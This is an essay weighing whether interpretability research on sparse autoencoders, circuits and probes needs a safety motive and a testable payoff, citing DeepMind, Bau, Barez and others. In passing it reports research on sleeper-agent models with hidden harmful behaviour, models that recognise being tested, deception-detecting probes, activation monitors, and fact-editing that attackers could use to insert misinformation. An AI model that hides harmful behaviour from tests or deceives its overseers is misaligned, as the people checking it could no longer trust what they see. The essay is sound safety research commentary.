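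A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that nobody can foresee the uses of the most important discoveries. The commenter's examples are Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone limited themselves to plans that would work within ten years.

This is a good objection to requiring a known use, but a weaker objection to requiring a test. Newton's theory made predictions about the planets that astronomers could check. DeepMind's team would accept a similar test in interpretability. For example, if researchers believe that a single direction controls refusal, they can remove it and see whether the model starts complying with harmful requests.

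### The case for building tools first

SAEs had to work on language models before anyone could test them on deception. Cunningham and colleagues got them working in 2023, on models too small to plan a deception. The DeepMind team points out that models have only recently begun to show behaviour such as recognising when they are being tested, and that researchers now have better ways to plant a hidden goal in a model and study it. Researchers in 2023 therefore had far less to test a deception detector on.

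Researchers can also divide the work. Designing an SAE and running a safety audit take different skills, and if every team had to do both, there would probably be fewer good SAEs and audits. An author can sincerely hope for a distant benefit. A biologist may study cell division because she wants to cure cancer, and nobody expects each of her papers to include a treatment.

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) defends research with no practical purpose. Bau replied to Nanda at a NeurIPS workshop with a story about Venetian glass. Craftsmen used it for spectacles, and others combined lenses into spyglasses for identifying distant ships. Galileo then pointed his telescope at the sky instead of at ships and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau believes AI offers a similar chance to learn what thinking is.

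A reader objected that Galileo hadn't acted out of idle curiosity, because he hoped to settle a debate about the Earth's place in the universe. Bau agreed and revised the essay. In the story, practical tools also led to scientific knowledge, rather than the reverse. The story is a good argument for researchers who say they want to understand neural networks, but it doesn't help those who cite deception as a motivation and never return to it.

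For this defence to mean anything, some evidence has to be able to count against it:

| What should happen if building first works | What would count against it | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Other researchers try the tools on safety tasks | Years pass and hardly anyone tries | Several teams have tried SAEs; few have tried circuits |
| The tools sometimes beat simpler methods | They keep losing, even after improvements | SAEs have usually lost, with some exceptions |
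| Tool builders respond to the results | They repeat the same promises regardless | DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority; nobody seems to have tracked introductions |

SAEs do fairly well on the first test. DeepMind published its results on harmful requests about 18 months after Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which isn't long for a new method.

There are also signs that further work can succeed where early experiments fail. SAEs did worse than existing methods in Farrell and colleagues' experiment on making a model forget dangerous biology. A later method, PISCES, uses an SAE to find the parts of a model's weights associated with a concept and edits them permanently. According to Barez and colleagues, PISCES reduces accuracy on the unwanted concept almost to chance and does less damage to other knowledge than the methods it was compared with. The two studies don't show how much of the improvement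 came from the SAEs.

Circuit research has had more time but has produced fewer safety results. Wang and colleagues published the names circuit in November 2022, and there are still few tests of circuits on safety problems. Marks and colleagues ran one of them, removing gender features from a classifier. Barez and colleagues describe how a monitor could watch a model's circuits for signs that it was about to explain how to make a bomb, but their example is hypothetical. The defence still excuses individual circuit papers, since any one team can leave the safety test to others, but it is becoming less convincing for circuit research as a whole.

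A study by Marius Mosbach and colleagues, which Orgad and colleagues cite, also counts against the defence. In the study, most citations of interpretability papers didn't credit them with a change to how researchers train, design or evaluate models. Researchers seem to take ideas from these papers more than tools. But the study covers interpretability in general, so the rate could be different for SAE and circuit papers.

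### When papers without a safety motive help safety

Safety researchers also use tools from papers that never mentioned safety. The probes that now detect harmful requests and deceptive answers came from language researchers' work on grammar and meaning, and SAEs build on ideas from neuroscience.

Orgad and colleagues give another example of basic research that became useful later. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that certain layers of a language model work like a memory, matching patterns in the text and retrieving associated information. They didn't recommend a use for this idea, but other researchers later built on it to edit individual facts in a model. Such methods could remove a dangerous association, although Barez and colleagues warn that an attacker could use them to insert misinformation.

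Basic findings can also make AI more capable, whatever motivated the research. Induction heads are attention heads that detect a repeated pattern and predict that it will continue. Orgad and colleagues write that the discovery of these heads influenced the design of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer for building language models. This is closer to what Ren and colleagues worry about than an SAE paper that has no effect.

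A safety motive in the introduction is neither necessary nor sufficient for a paper to help with safety. A funder who had supported only papers that cited safety would have missed the early work on probes. But people may remember the grammar papers that led to a safety tool and forget the many that didn't. Researchers could take, say, 100 SAE and circuit papers with a stated safety motive and 100 without, and check how often later safety experiments used the methods from each group. The stated motive would be almost no help in predicting a paper's eventual use if the rates were 20% and 18%, but funders would have good reason to consider it if they were 20% and 2%.

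### Does understanding a model make it safer?

Barez and colleagues focus on whether mechanistic methods help with tasks such as detecting deception, and whether people could do those tasks just as well without them. They conclude that interpretability should be one of several independent safeguards, because no current method can guarantee that a model is safe.

The evidence is mixed on whether examining a model's internals helps. It clearly helped when researchers trained "sleeper agents", models with harmful behaviour that standard tests don't reveal, and others detected that behaviour from the models' activations. But AI agents given tools for reading another model's activations didn't clearly investigate it any better than they could by studying its behaviour. Finding a circuit for refusal also doesn't settle which requests a model should refuse, since that depends on what people want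 from the model.

Barez and colleagues expect mechanistic analysis to remain indispensable in the near term for diagnosing failures that behavioural tests miss. This is a strong claim, given that they also call the link between understanding and safety largely untested. It is easier to defend if "mechanistic" includes simple probes, which have the best results so far, than if it means only SAEs and circuits. They also think better training might prevent many of the failures that researchers now have to look inside a model to find. If so, tool builders may have less time to prove their methods useful than advocates of patience assume.
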